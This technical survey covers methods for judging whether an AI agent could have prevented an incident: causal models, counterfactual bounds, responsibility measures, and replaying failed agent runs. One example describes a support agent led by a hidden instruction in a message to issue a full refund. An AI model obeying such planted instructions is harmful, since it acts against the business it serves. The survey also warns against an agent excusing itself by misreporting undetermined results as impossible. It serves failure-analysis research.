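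Lyon and van Berkel use the algorithm to check which duties an agent has, whether a planned action complies with them, and whether the agent can fulfil them all together. They accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions. Speed matters less for a review after an incident, which can usually wait.

Other programs check a given model. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote one in 2021 that determines whether an obligation holds in the model, using a version of Horty's logic combined with CTL*. PRISM-games is a widely used program for games that involve chance. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends it to cases where the modeller knows only a range for each probability. The extended program computes what the agents can guarantee under the worst values in those ranges, and the paper demonstrates it on large benchmarks. This would suit an investigator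 who knows only that a disk fails between 1% and 3% of the time.

*Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (2026) shows how far worst-case complexity and practice can differ. It studies teams whose members may act at random but cannot coordinate their random choices, as when separate programs each draw their own numbers. Deciding whether such a team can reach a goal with at least a given probability is in ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class lies within PSPACE.

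When the researchers encoded a whole game as one such formula, the solvers often ran out of time. Their heuristic methods took about as long as PRISM-games, which solves an easier version of the game, and the results were close to the true values. But the heuristics never overestimate what a team can achieve, and they may underestimate it. If they find that two agents could have kept the data safe with a probability of 80%, the true figure is at least 80% and may be higher. The heuristics can therefore support the claim that a team could have made harm unlikely, but they cannot establish that the team had no better option.

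### What the worst case leaves open

A completeness result describes the hardest inputs of each length, and ordinary incidents may not resemble them. In many cases, every other agent has one action that is at least as harmful as its alternatives, whatever the rest do. For a factory by the river, that action is dumping its stock. A program can then check the guarantee reading by assuming that all the others take their most harmful action and testing whether one of the agent's own actions still avoids the harm. With 60 factories there are more than a quintillion action profiles, but the program only has to add up the other 59 stocks and check whether the total is below 15 kg.

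Cases without this structure may still be manageable. Schwarzentruber and Semmling recommend SAT techniques for the NP-complete fragments. A solver may quickly answer a question with hundreds of variables but fail on a much smaller one, so the agent should report a timeout as "not determined". If it reported "I could not have prevented it" instead, it would excuse itself whenever a question was too hard for the solver to answer in time.

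Undecidability has even less effect on a single review. No program can decide the validity of every formula of group STIT, but a program can always check such a formula in a finite model of one moment, given enough time and memory. Undecidability mainly affects developers who want to prove claims about all possible situations, such as that a set of reporting rules never leads to a contradiction. They can avoid it by using the guarantee reading for individual agents or staying within one of the decidable fragments.

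So computing the judgment is seldom the main obstacle when an incident involves a few agents and a clear rule. But a solver takes the rule as given. If the rule is that a backup always preserves the records, the solver will find that the maintenance agent could have prevented the loss, even if the backup would have failed halfway through.

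## Working out what the other action would have led to

The logics of agency start from a tree that already gives the outcome of every combination of actions. An agent reviewing an incident has no such tree. Its log covers only the history that happened, so the agent has to work out the other histories from what it knows about how the system behaves.

### Equations and hidden noise

A structural causal model describes that behaviour with equations. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) divides the model's variables into two groups. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and represent the hidden noise, such as whether a disk is about to fail. Endogenous variables get their values from the equations. To intervene on a variable, a modeller replaces its equation with a constant.

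In the backup case, let B mean that the agent takes a backup, R that the operator runs the migration and L that there is data loss. The hidden variable F is true on nights when a backup would fail halfway. The equation for the loss is

L = R ∧ (¬B ∨ F)

Answering a counterfactual question then takes three steps, which *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists as abduction, action and prediction:

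1. **Abduction.** Infer the hidden noise from what happened. On h3 the agent skipped the backup, so the loss reveals nothing about F. If backups fail on 2% of nights, the probability of F stays at 2%.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for B with "B is true".
3. **Prediction.** Recompute the outcome with the same noise. The migration still runs, so the data are lost only if F is true. A backup would have saved them with a probability of 98%.

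If the log also shows disk errors from five minutes earlier, abduction raises the probability of F, which lowers the answer. An agent that skipped this step would report how reliable backups usually are instead of how likely a backup was to work that night.

The equations can also include other people's reactions, which the others-fixed reading leaves out. If the operator checks for a backup before deciding, B appears in the equation for R, so the third step also recomputes the operator's decision.

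Predicting the effect of a future backup requires less than working out what a past one would have done. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that answering a question about an intervention requires only the changed equations, while answering a counterfactual question also requires the original equations, which describe what happened, with the same noise in both. This shared noise makes counterfactuals hard to test.

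### When perfect experiments don't settle the answer

Suppose the agent can write each night's backup to disk 1 or disk 2, but not both. An engineer has tested the disks for years, choosing between them at random, and each has failed half the time. Tonight the agent writes to disk 1, the backup fails and the data are lost. Would disk 2 have worked?

Two models fit the engineer's data perfectly. In both, a hidden coin lands heads or tails each night. In one, the disks share a power supply that fails on heads. In the other, a faulty controller cuts off disk 1 on heads and disk 2 on tails.

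| Model | Disk 1 fails on | Disk 2 fails on | Failure rate of each disk | After disk 1 failed, disk 2 would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coin | heads | heads | 50% | failed |
| Opposite coins | heads | tails | 50% | worked |

No experiment that uses one disk per night can distinguish these models, however long it runs. If each disk had its own independent coin, the data would again be the same, and the answer would be 50%. Mixtures of the models give every other probability between 0 and 1.

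This is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) reports that for all but exceptional causal models, there is another model that agrees on the results of interventions but disagrees on counterfactuals. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) therefore separates the effect of each action, which experiments can usually test, from how the results of different actions are related, which they cannot. Analysts then choose the untestable part openly, which is better than leaving the choice implicit in an equation.

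Better access to the system can sometimes make the assumption unnecessary. An engineer could write the same backup to both disks on one night, or open the server and find the shared power supply. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term "realizability" for whether physical operations can produce the samples needed to answer a counterfactual question.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such operation. The operation interrupts an agent just before it acts, records the action it intended, and then randomises what it does. Over many nights, this would show how often a backup saves the data when the agent was about to skip it. It would not identify the nights when skipping the backup would have lost data, because nobody can observe the results of both actions on the same night.

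### Bounds on whether the safer action would have helped

Experiments can still narrow the answer. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without an action, given that both occurred. For an agent judging a chance event, this is close to the meaning of "could I have prevented it?"

Suppose the prescribing agent chose treatment B (30% risk of death) over C (10%), and the patient died. Of 100 similar patients, 30 would die after B and 10 after C. At most 10 of the 30 would also have died after C, so C would have saved at least 20 of them. It would have saved all 30 if the 10 who die after C would all survive B, perhaps because they are allergic to C. The probability that C would have saved this patient is therefore between 2/3 and 1.

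In general, let r be the risk after the action taken and s the risk after the alternative. If r is at least as large as s, the bounds are

(r − s)/r ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(r, 1 − s)/r

If s is larger, the lower bound is zero. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further data or assumptions.

| Action taken | Alternative | Probability that the alternative would have avoided the harm |
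|---|---|---|
| Treatment B, 30% | Treatment C, 10% | 67% to 100% |
| Treatment A, 55% | Treatment C, 10% | 82% to 100% |
| Treatment A, 55% | Treatment B, 30% | 45% to 100% |
| Disk 1, 50% | Disk 2, 50% | 0% to 100% |

Monotonicity here means that C never kills anyone who would have survived B. Under this assumption, the answer is exactly 2/3, the lower end of the range. Doctors may have good medical reasons to assume monotonicity, but they cannot establish it from the death rates alone.

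Courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if the exposure more than doubled its risk. Tian and Pearl show that this is a cautious version of "more probable than not", because a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%. The probability can also be that high when the risk is less than doubled. Treatment A's risk is less than twice B's, yet B might have saved every patient who died after A. An agent that relied on the courts' test to report "B would probably not have helped" would be claiming more than the data support.

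The formula assumes that patients who receive one treatment are no sicker than those who receive the other. An agent that chooses treatments by examining its patients breaks this assumption, but combining records with experiments may then reveal more than either does alone. Suppose an agent gives B to 100 patients and C to another 100, and 20 in each group die. From the records, the treatments look equally dangerous. A separate experiment shows that C kills 10% of all such patients, so, ignoring sampling error, 20 of the 200 would have died if all had received C. The C group accounts for all 20 of those deaths, so C would have killed nobody in the B group and would have saved the 20 patients who died after B.

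The outcome of an alternative is harder to work out over a long sequence of decisions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that bounds which allow for every compatible causal model are often too wide to be useful, and that they widen with each step. If an alternative plan has ten steps, and the data guarantee only a 2/3 chance that each would have gone well, the guaranteed chance that the whole plan would have gone well is below 2%.

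Many researchers avoid wide bounds by assuming a particular causal model. A popular one is the Gumbel-max model, which Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). It scores each possible outcome by adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst infers which random numbers could have produced the actual outcome and reuses them with the probabilities under the other action.

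The model gives a definite answer even when the data don't determine one. In the example with the power supply and the controller, both disks have the same failure rate, so the same random numbers produce the same result. The model therefore implies that disk 2 would have failed too, which is wrong if the controller was at fault. For the patient who died after B, the model gives 2/3, the lowest value that the data allow. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) shows how to compute cautious bounds under the Gumbel-max model when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. These bounds account for errors in the estimates but still rely on the model's assumption.

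### Actual causes

An agent may also need to say whether its action caused the outcome. Halpern and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed structural causal models, proposed a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. In Halpern's modified version of 2015, a setting of one or more variables is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** The variables had those values, and the outcome happened.
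- **AC2.** With some other values for these variables, the outcome would not have happened, provided that a suitable set of other variables (possibly none) stayed at their actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of the setting meets the first two conditions.

If AC2 is satisfied without holding anything fixed, the setting is a but-for cause. On h3, skipping the backup and running the migration are each but-for causes of the loss. All versions of the definition count but-for causes as causes.

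Holding variables fixed matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In a version of the bottle example without chance, Suzy and Billy both throw accurately, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. The causal model adds variables for whose rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle doesn't break without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause because the bottle would still have broken without it, whichever actual facts are held fixed.

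Suzy caused the breakage but could not have prevented it on either reading, because Billy's throw was enough by itself. The same would be true of a cleanup agent whose command deleted a folder one second before another agent's identical command arrived.

The choice of variables can change the result. If a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it treats Suzy's and Billy's throws the same way. The modified definition then counts the two throws together as the cause, and each throw as part of it. The earlier definitions count each throw as a cause on its own, because they let the modeller change other variables as well as freeze them. The 2001 version allowed too many such changes. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) retells a counterexample in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires, while another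 shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 definition made loading the unused gun a cause of the death, and the 2005 update corrected this.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these definitions treat causation as yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. An action that is not a cause has degree zero. If a candidate wins 6 votes to 5, each supporter has degree 1, because one changed vote would have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others must change sides before any single vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

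By this measure, two factories that each dump 20 kg of pollutant into the river have degree 1/2, although neither could have prevented the fish's death. The measure therefore assigns each factory some responsibility even in a responsibility gap. But the degree falls as the number of culprits rises. With 60 such factories, each has degree 1/60, so an agent could report a tiny degree only because everyone else behaved as badly. The degrees also need not add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that they do not behave like probabilities, and the eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6.

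Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure before anything goes wrong, to design robust systems. A component with degree 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure, so designers should keep every component's degree low.

An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of their rifles holds a live bullet, but they don't know which. The marksman who fired the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

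Like Broersen's definition of an attempt, this average distinguishes a wrong guess from no attempt. Suppose exactly one of two disks works, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the working one, and the migration is certain to run. If the agent skips the backup, the data is lost in both possible situations, and in each of them writing to the working disk would have saved it, so the degree of blame is 1. If the agent instead writes to a disk chosen blindly, the data is lost in only one of the two situations, so the degree is 1/2.

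The result is harsher for the agent that had one attempt at a six-digit code. Whatever it entered, its entry would be a cause of the fire if any of the other 999,999 codes were correct, so its degree of blame is almost 1, even though it had no better option. The earlier measure of blameworthiness, which compares the risks of the available actions, gives zero. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgments need to consider.

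They also show that the degree of blame depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. A doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of zero under the doctor's own beliefs, but a high one under the beliefs a careful doctor would have had. An agent that calculates its own blame should therefore state which beliefs it used.

### The cost of finding causes

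Checking for an actual cause can take two searches, one to find a witness (the alternative values and the variables to hold fixed) and one to confirm that no smaller cause would do. Problems in the complexity class D1 combine an NP question with a co-NP question and require "yes" to both. D2 is defined the same way, with Σ2 and Π2. In the table, n is the size of the input.

| Task | 2001 definition, yes-or-no variables | 2001 definition, any variables | 2005 definition |
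|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether something is a cause | NP-complete | Σ2-complete | D2-complete |
| Computing the degree of responsibility | about log n questions to an NP solver | about log n questions to a Σ2 solver | about log n questions to a D2 solver |
| Computing the degree of blame | one batch of questions to an NP solver | one batch of questions to a Σ2 solver | one batch of questions to a D2 solver |

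Under the 2001 definition a cause is always a single variable, so there is no need to search for smaller causes. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues prove their results for the 2005 definition, under which a cause may need several variables. A program can find the degree of responsibility with few questions because each answer halves the range of possible values. Testing for a cause is D1-complete under the modified definition, which takes less computation than the 2005 version. Testing for a but-for cause takes even less, since the program only recomputes the outcome once for each alternative value.

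### Connecting causes with strategies

Streit accepts that STIT logic cannot fully encode causal reasoning. In the bottle example, Suzy's and Billy's throws each guarantee that the bottle breaks, so in STIT terms both of them see to it, and their choices don't show whose rock hit it. STIT models also have no equations for computing how one agent would have responded to another, and no hidden noise that links the actual outcome with the alternatives.

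Causal models do not mark which variables are somebody's choices, so they cannot directly express what a group could have guaranteed whatever the others did. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, add that these models lack a treatment of time and do not separate actions from effects. Their alternative takes a recorded sequence of actions, removes the opening part, drops any later action that has become impossible, and checks whether the outcome still occurs. For example, a robot that never picks up a vase cannot drop it later. The remaining actions stay as they were, even where a real agent would have changed its plans.

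Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game. Each variable that an agent controls becomes a move, and agents whose variables depend on others move later. In their main example, a distracted driver is heading towards an obstacle. A detector signals the obstacle and a driving assistant brakes, so there is no collision.

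If the detector had sent no signal, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed, so the signal is a but-for cause of the car's safety. If an analyst instead held the assistant's braking fixed, as the others-fixed reading requires, the signal would seem to make no difference. Kerkhove and colleagues let the other agents follow their equations. This gives a third reading of "could have prevented", between the two used so far, in which the agent had an action that would have avoided the outcome, given how the others would have responded. People usually want this reading for an incident in which agents react to each other, but it needs a reliable model of those reactions.

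Kerkhove and colleagues state that a group's actions are a but-for cause exactly when the group had a strategy of this kind. If the actions are a but-for cause, the group did have such a strategy. The converse holds only if the group is minimal, which they do not check in their proof. Otherwise the group could include a bystander, such as the receptionist, whose conduct is no part of the cause. For causes that require holding variables fixed, an analyst must already know which variables those are. The method also covers only one setting of the hidden noise at a time and does not handle chance or feedback loops.

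### Predicting what a language model would have done

The other agents in an incident may be language models, and nobody can write simple equations for their behavior. If the operator who ran the migration was one, working out the effect of a backup means predicting what it would have done after reading that a backup existed.

Token-level methods apply the Gumbel-max model to every token. They infer random numbers that fit the tokens the language model produced, change the prompt and generate again with those numbers. This always makes the original tokens more likely, whatever they mean in the new situation.

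*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* illustrates the problem with a text game. An agent meets a bear and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). It chooses option 2. The task is to work out what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 means facing the animal and options 1 and 3 are cautious. A token-level method makes option 2 more likely in the lion scene because the agent chose option 2 with the bear, so hiding from the bear counts as evidence that the agent would face the lion.

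The paper's own method first classifies the action by its meaning, here as courageous or cautious. It infers the noise behind that classification, works out the likely classification in the new scene, and then finds actions that match. Seeing the agent hide from the bear therefore makes options 1 and 3 more likely. The method needs many samples from the language model but no access to its internals.

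In one experiment, researchers altered GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, so that its biographies of men would be about women instead. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and 4% with the meaning-based method. When the researchers changed a word in prompts taken from online comments, the main emotion in Llama-3.2-1B's text changed in 37% of cases with the token-level method and 5% with the meaning-based one. The meaning-based method had a smaller advantage when another language model had to find the categories itself, with rates of 67% for the token-level method and 41% for the meaning-based one.

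These figures measure whether the method preserves the features it was designed to preserve. They don't show that the agent would have acted that way, and someone still has to choose the features. An agent that hid from the bear might be cautious, or it might like hiding. The paper proves that its counterfactuals, averaged over the noise, reproduce the language model's ordinary output distribution. Token-level counterfactuals do the same, so we can't decide between them by ordinary sampling, just as we couldn't decide between the two coins by testing one disk per night. On Beckers's account of sampling, what the agent did about the bear is irrelevant to what it would have done about the lion.

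A prediction about what an agent would have done can rest on knowledge of similar agents, rather than on definition alone. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), an analyst knows that agents of a certain kind mostly stick to one colour of reward. One of them takes a red reward behind the left gate. The analyst infers a 99.6% probability that it prefers red, and predicts that it would also have taken red behind the right gate. An analyst who can reset the episode can open the right gate and watch what the agent does, without needing to know about other agents.

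## Checking the answer by re-running the episode

When the agent is a program working inside other software, an engineer can often try the other action instead of only reasoning about it. Such a replay takes five steps:

1. Restore the files, databases and conversation to their state just before the chosen step.
2. Replace the agent's action at that step with a different one.
3. Let the agent continue on its own.
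4. Score the result with a fixed test, such as whether all the records survive.
5. Repeat with fresh random draws, because the agent and its tools may behave differently each time.

For h3, the engineer would restore the server as it was that evening, run the backup command, start the migration and count the records. If the records survive in 49 of 50 replays, the estimated chance that a backup saves them is 98%. The engineer doesn't have to write an equation for the loss. If a disk was already failing that night, the restored copy includes the fault.

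But each replay redraws anything that chance decides after the starting point. Replays therefore measure the risk that follows each action, not whether the alternative would have worked given the chance events of the original episode. Tian and Pearl's bounds use those risks to give a range for the probability that the alternative would have avoided the failure. Replay is most informative about failures that happen almost every time. If the original action fails in 95% of replays and the alternative in 45%, the range is 53% to 58%, ignoring sampling error. With failure rates of 60% and 30%, it is 50% to 100%.

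### Finding the step that mattered

A failed run may have a hundred steps, so an investigator first needs to know which one to replace. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the run as a structural causal model and offers five changes: redraw the agent's action from the same language model, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different language model from that step on. The method is based on redrawing, which keeps all earlier steps, draws the chosen step again, continues the run from there many times, and compares the outcomes with the original failure.

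Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless greeting can seem to matter only because the agent's real decision, which comes later, is redrawn too. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. In one example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, and the method picks that earlier step.

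Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The run always fails if both steps are kept as recorded and fails 9% of the time if both are redrawn, so there are 91 percentage points to divide between them. Redrawing the earlier step means redrawing the later one too, so the earlier step gets all 91 points. Redrawing only the later step gives it 70, and the total of 161 is more than there is to divide. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over the order in which the steps are fixed at their recorded actions. Fixing the first step raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and fixing the second raises it from 30% to 100%. Each step can be fixed first or second, so each gets (21 + 70)/2 = 45.5 points. Shah's estimates for this case were 44 and 45 points, with about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shah tested the method only on artificial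 models like this one, where the right answer is known.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs of a coding agent. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and counted how often it succeeded. The drops between steps add up to the chance of success at the start, so each step's share of the loss can be read as its degree of responsibility, with the shares summing to 1. In 17 runs, a single drop made up at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop often came at an unremarkable moment. In one run, the agent searched for the wrong class at step 6, and successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none.

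Each run took about 331 restarts, and simulations suggest that even a search nearly this large finds the exact step only 28% of the time. The point of no return, after which the chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence, is a more reliable thing to report.

But these methods describe what the agent tends to do. An agent may have a good action available at step 50 and never choose it in 24 restarts. Redrawing with new seeds shows which steps to examine, but finding out whether the agent could have prevented the failure requires forcing a different action.

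### One success in several tries

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) forces such actions. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes up to three corrected versions. The step counts as responsible for the failure if at least one of these versions makes the run succeed. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates ranging from 21.9% on difficult web-search questions to 52.4% on school mathematics.

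The rule resembles the definitions of "could have prevented", which also require that at least one action works. It goes wrong when runs sometimes succeed by chance. If an irrelevant replacement still succeeds 20% of the time, all five tries fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the outcome flips at least once with probability of about 67%. The table gives the probability that an irrelevant replacement passes under three rules.

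| Chance of success per try | At least 1 of 3 | At least 1 of 5 | At least 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 10% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 50% |

If a run has ten irrelevant steps and each try has a 20% chance of success, testing every step with three replacements would wrongly mark about five of them as responsible. More tries make this worse, although they normally make an experiment more reliable.

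For the web-search tasks, CausalFlow uses a language model to predict whether a repair would have worked, instead of executing the changed run. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two web benchmarks and lowered the repair rates from 21.9% to 19.9% and from 44.5% to 38.4%.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *DoVer*. They studied teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, plans and instructs the others. Their system edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its messages, then resumes from a saved checkpoint. It does this three times and counts the diagnosis as validated only if at least two runs succeed. Success rates after the edits were 17.6% on two sets of harder assistant tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on mathematics problems. The design includes no restarts without an edit, so we can't tell how many of these runs would have succeeded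 anyway. Two self-correction methods fixed none of the 26 failures in one of the sets, but they revised the answer at the end instead of restarting partway through.

Between 29% and 67% of the edits on the assistant tasks were inconclusive, often because the other agents did not follow the new instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages solved three of these cases. Before the upgrade, the orchestrator could not have prevented the failure by giving that instruction, even though it looked sensible.

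### Control runs

The remedy for lucky successes is to replay the original action as well. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. Its score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the agent's own action

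Each rate comes from five continuations from the same restored state. Canale and Soulis call the second rate a placebo. They discard explanatory text from the replacement action so that the model cannot pass the agent a plan. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 percentage points.

They kept only failures that the agent repaired at most once in five unaided restarts, and unaided restarts succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. This screening is rough, since a failure that the agent repairs 40% of the time would pass it about a third of the time, so subtracting the placebo is still necessary. They also cite a study in which 6.9% of unguided reruns succeeded on a different set of failures. At that rate, the "at least one of three" rule would pass an irrelevant replacement 19% of the time.

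Chance can play a much larger part. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran an unchanged robot controller three times from each of many starting seeds. In four settings, the three outcomes disagreed on 39% to 60% of the seeds. With the controller's own random draws also fixed, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds tested. Success rates drifted over a range of 14.5 percentage points across eleven rounds of identical code, so control runs should be done alongside the replays, not taken from an old baseline. The paper also counts the successful runs that an intervention breaks, which a review that replays only failures would miss.

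Pairing runs by seed makes the comparison more precise. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, uses each seed for two runs, one with the helpful information and one with a placebo, and counts only the seeds where the outcomes differ. Suppose that on nine of those seeds only the run with the information succeeds, and on one only the placebo run does. If the information made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

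Good advice might help at any step, so a placebo control does not show that the choice of step mattered. In *REFLECT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) patch a suspected step, replay the run and use the result to revise the diagnosis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that REFLECT's controls include a patch at the wrong step as well as a placebo. If the patch works just as well at the wrong step, the replay is evidence that the advice helps, but not that the diagnosis is correct.

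### Whether the restored run is the same run

All of this assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 states of a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random. They saved each state, restored it and continued with a fixed script. The restored copies matched the saved state byte for byte, and five copies of a state always behaved alike. But they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

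The saved state omitted the program's position in its stream of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every difference. An engineer who only compared the copies with each other would have found nothing wrong. The final scores did not change in any state, but the script retried failed calls until they worked, which a real agent might not do.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore a state from the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and continue the same agent. They should also restore the state without any change and report how closely it reproduces the original run. The standard covers four kinds of change:

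- repairing errors in the history;
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as a tool instead of the agent itself;
- substituting harmless text of the same length;
- inserting an error that was not there.

The paper found no measured agreement rate reported for any of the systems it compared, including Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer and REFLECT. Exact agreement may be impossible when a language model runs on someone else's servers. In a small test, resending identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model reproduced none of four answers, while a server the researchers controlled reproduced all 34. With hosted models, an investigator would have to show that restored and original runs have similar distributions of results. The standard is still a proposal, since neither of the paper's own measurements applies it to a real failure.

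Changing the agent's history without changing its environment can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If a database has been wiped and an engineer edits the log to show the records intact, the agent continues with a false belief. This replay measures the effect of what the agent was shown. To measure the full effect of the error, the engineer has to restart the episode from a point before the error.

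Strict checks reduce the number of usable cases. Shen and colleagues dropped every run whose repeated commands gave different results from the log, and 74% of runs passed. The rest depended on outputs that varied between executions, so the findings may not apply to agents in less predictable surroundings. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) requires a full-length replay to reproduce the benchmark's own score, and excludes an airline task that failed this check. It then applies a known repair after each step. The share it counts as recoverable ranges from 7.6% for a coding agent to 87.4% for telephone support, although the coding figure depends heavily on how the repair is interpreted.

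### Which "could have prevented" a replay tests

Different replays support different claims about what the agent could have prevented.

| Result of the replays | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A replacement succeeds at least once | the outcome might have been avoided |
| It succeeds more often than the original action, with the other agents' actions kept as recorded | the agent could have lowered the risk, others held fixed |
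| It succeeds more often than the original action, with the other agents free to respond | the agent could have lowered the risk, given how the others would have responded |
| It succeeds whatever the other agents do | guarantee reading |

CausalFlow's rule belongs in the first row and has the same weakness as the others-fixed formula when chance is involved. DoVer lets the other agents respond to the edited message, so it tests whether the orchestrator could have prevented the failure given their responses. DoVer would belong in the third row if it added a placebo.

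Keeping later actions as recorded is seldom realistic. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first choice and let the agent choose again. At the next step, the agent made the same choice as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the two runs were already on quite different web pages. An investigator can still compare how such runs end, but can't compare them step by step.

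A single failed replay shows that the replacement did not guarantee success, but no number of successful replays can prove that it did. After five successes in five replays, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence, and it takes 59 successes in a row to show that failures occur less than 5% of the time. The guarantee also has to hold against the worst the other agents could do, not just what they usually do, so the engineer has to search for those worst actions and replay them too.

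A re-run can also supply knowledge the agent didn't have, which is easier to overlook. An investigator who replays the case of the safe and enters the correct code will open it every time, but that is no evidence that the agent knew the code. CausalFlow's repair prompts include the correct answer as a reference, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on the difficult web-search questions, where the main experiment had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Many of those repairs may therefore have relied on information the agent never had. On the programming tasks, where tests could check each repair, removing the answer did not lower performance.

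*Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) shows how such information leaks. A telephone-support agent tried to reset a setting on the customer's phone when it should have told the customer to do so. A corrector with access to the solution steered the agent in the right direction, but it could also reveal details that only the back-end system held. A separate checker therefore rejects corrections that succeed by disclosing such details. The corrector in ReplayRCA does not receive the solution, but it reads the whole failed run, including what the agent learned only after its mistake.

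*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores the same state twice, then runs the agent's actual action in one copy and an independently drawn alternative in the other. In both copies, the agent still sees only its own history, so its later choices can't use hidden information, but an alternative can still succeed by luck. To test the knowledge clause, an engineer must also vary what the agent could not see. In the two-disk case, the engineer replays "write to disk 1" once with disk 1 working and once with disk 2 working. The action fails in the second replay if the migration runs, so the agent did not know how to save the data.

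### Replaying with the same luck

Sometimes an investigator wants to re-run an episode with the same chance events as the original. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that turns an operator's request into settings for a mobile network and then reports how the network performed. The operator asks what the agent would have reported if the request had been different.

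The researchers record the random numbers that the language model uses to choose its words and reuse them with the new request. The model actually chooses words by the Gumbel-max method here, so the method is not just an assumption about the agent. The network's own noise is unknown, so a neural network infers plausible values from what happened, and a simulator applies them to the agent's new settings. In 92 of 100 test cases, a judging model found the resulting report closer to the true counterfactual than a fresh run of the network. The true counterfactual was available because the "real" network was an emulator that the researchers could rerun with the same seed.

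One reconstruction may still be wrong, so their full method, conformal counterfactual generation, produces a set of reports. It keeps candidates that are good enough and not too similar to those already in the set, and it stops when it has a sufficiently good one. Calibration cases with known answers determine the thresholds. If R is the probability that the set contains no adequate match to the true counterfactual, the guarantee is

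P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses both limits, ε and δ. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a method that misses in at most 10% of cases. If the researchers test one setting of the thresholds on 150 calibration cases, it passes only if it misses in at most 8 of them. If no setting passes, the method gives no answer.

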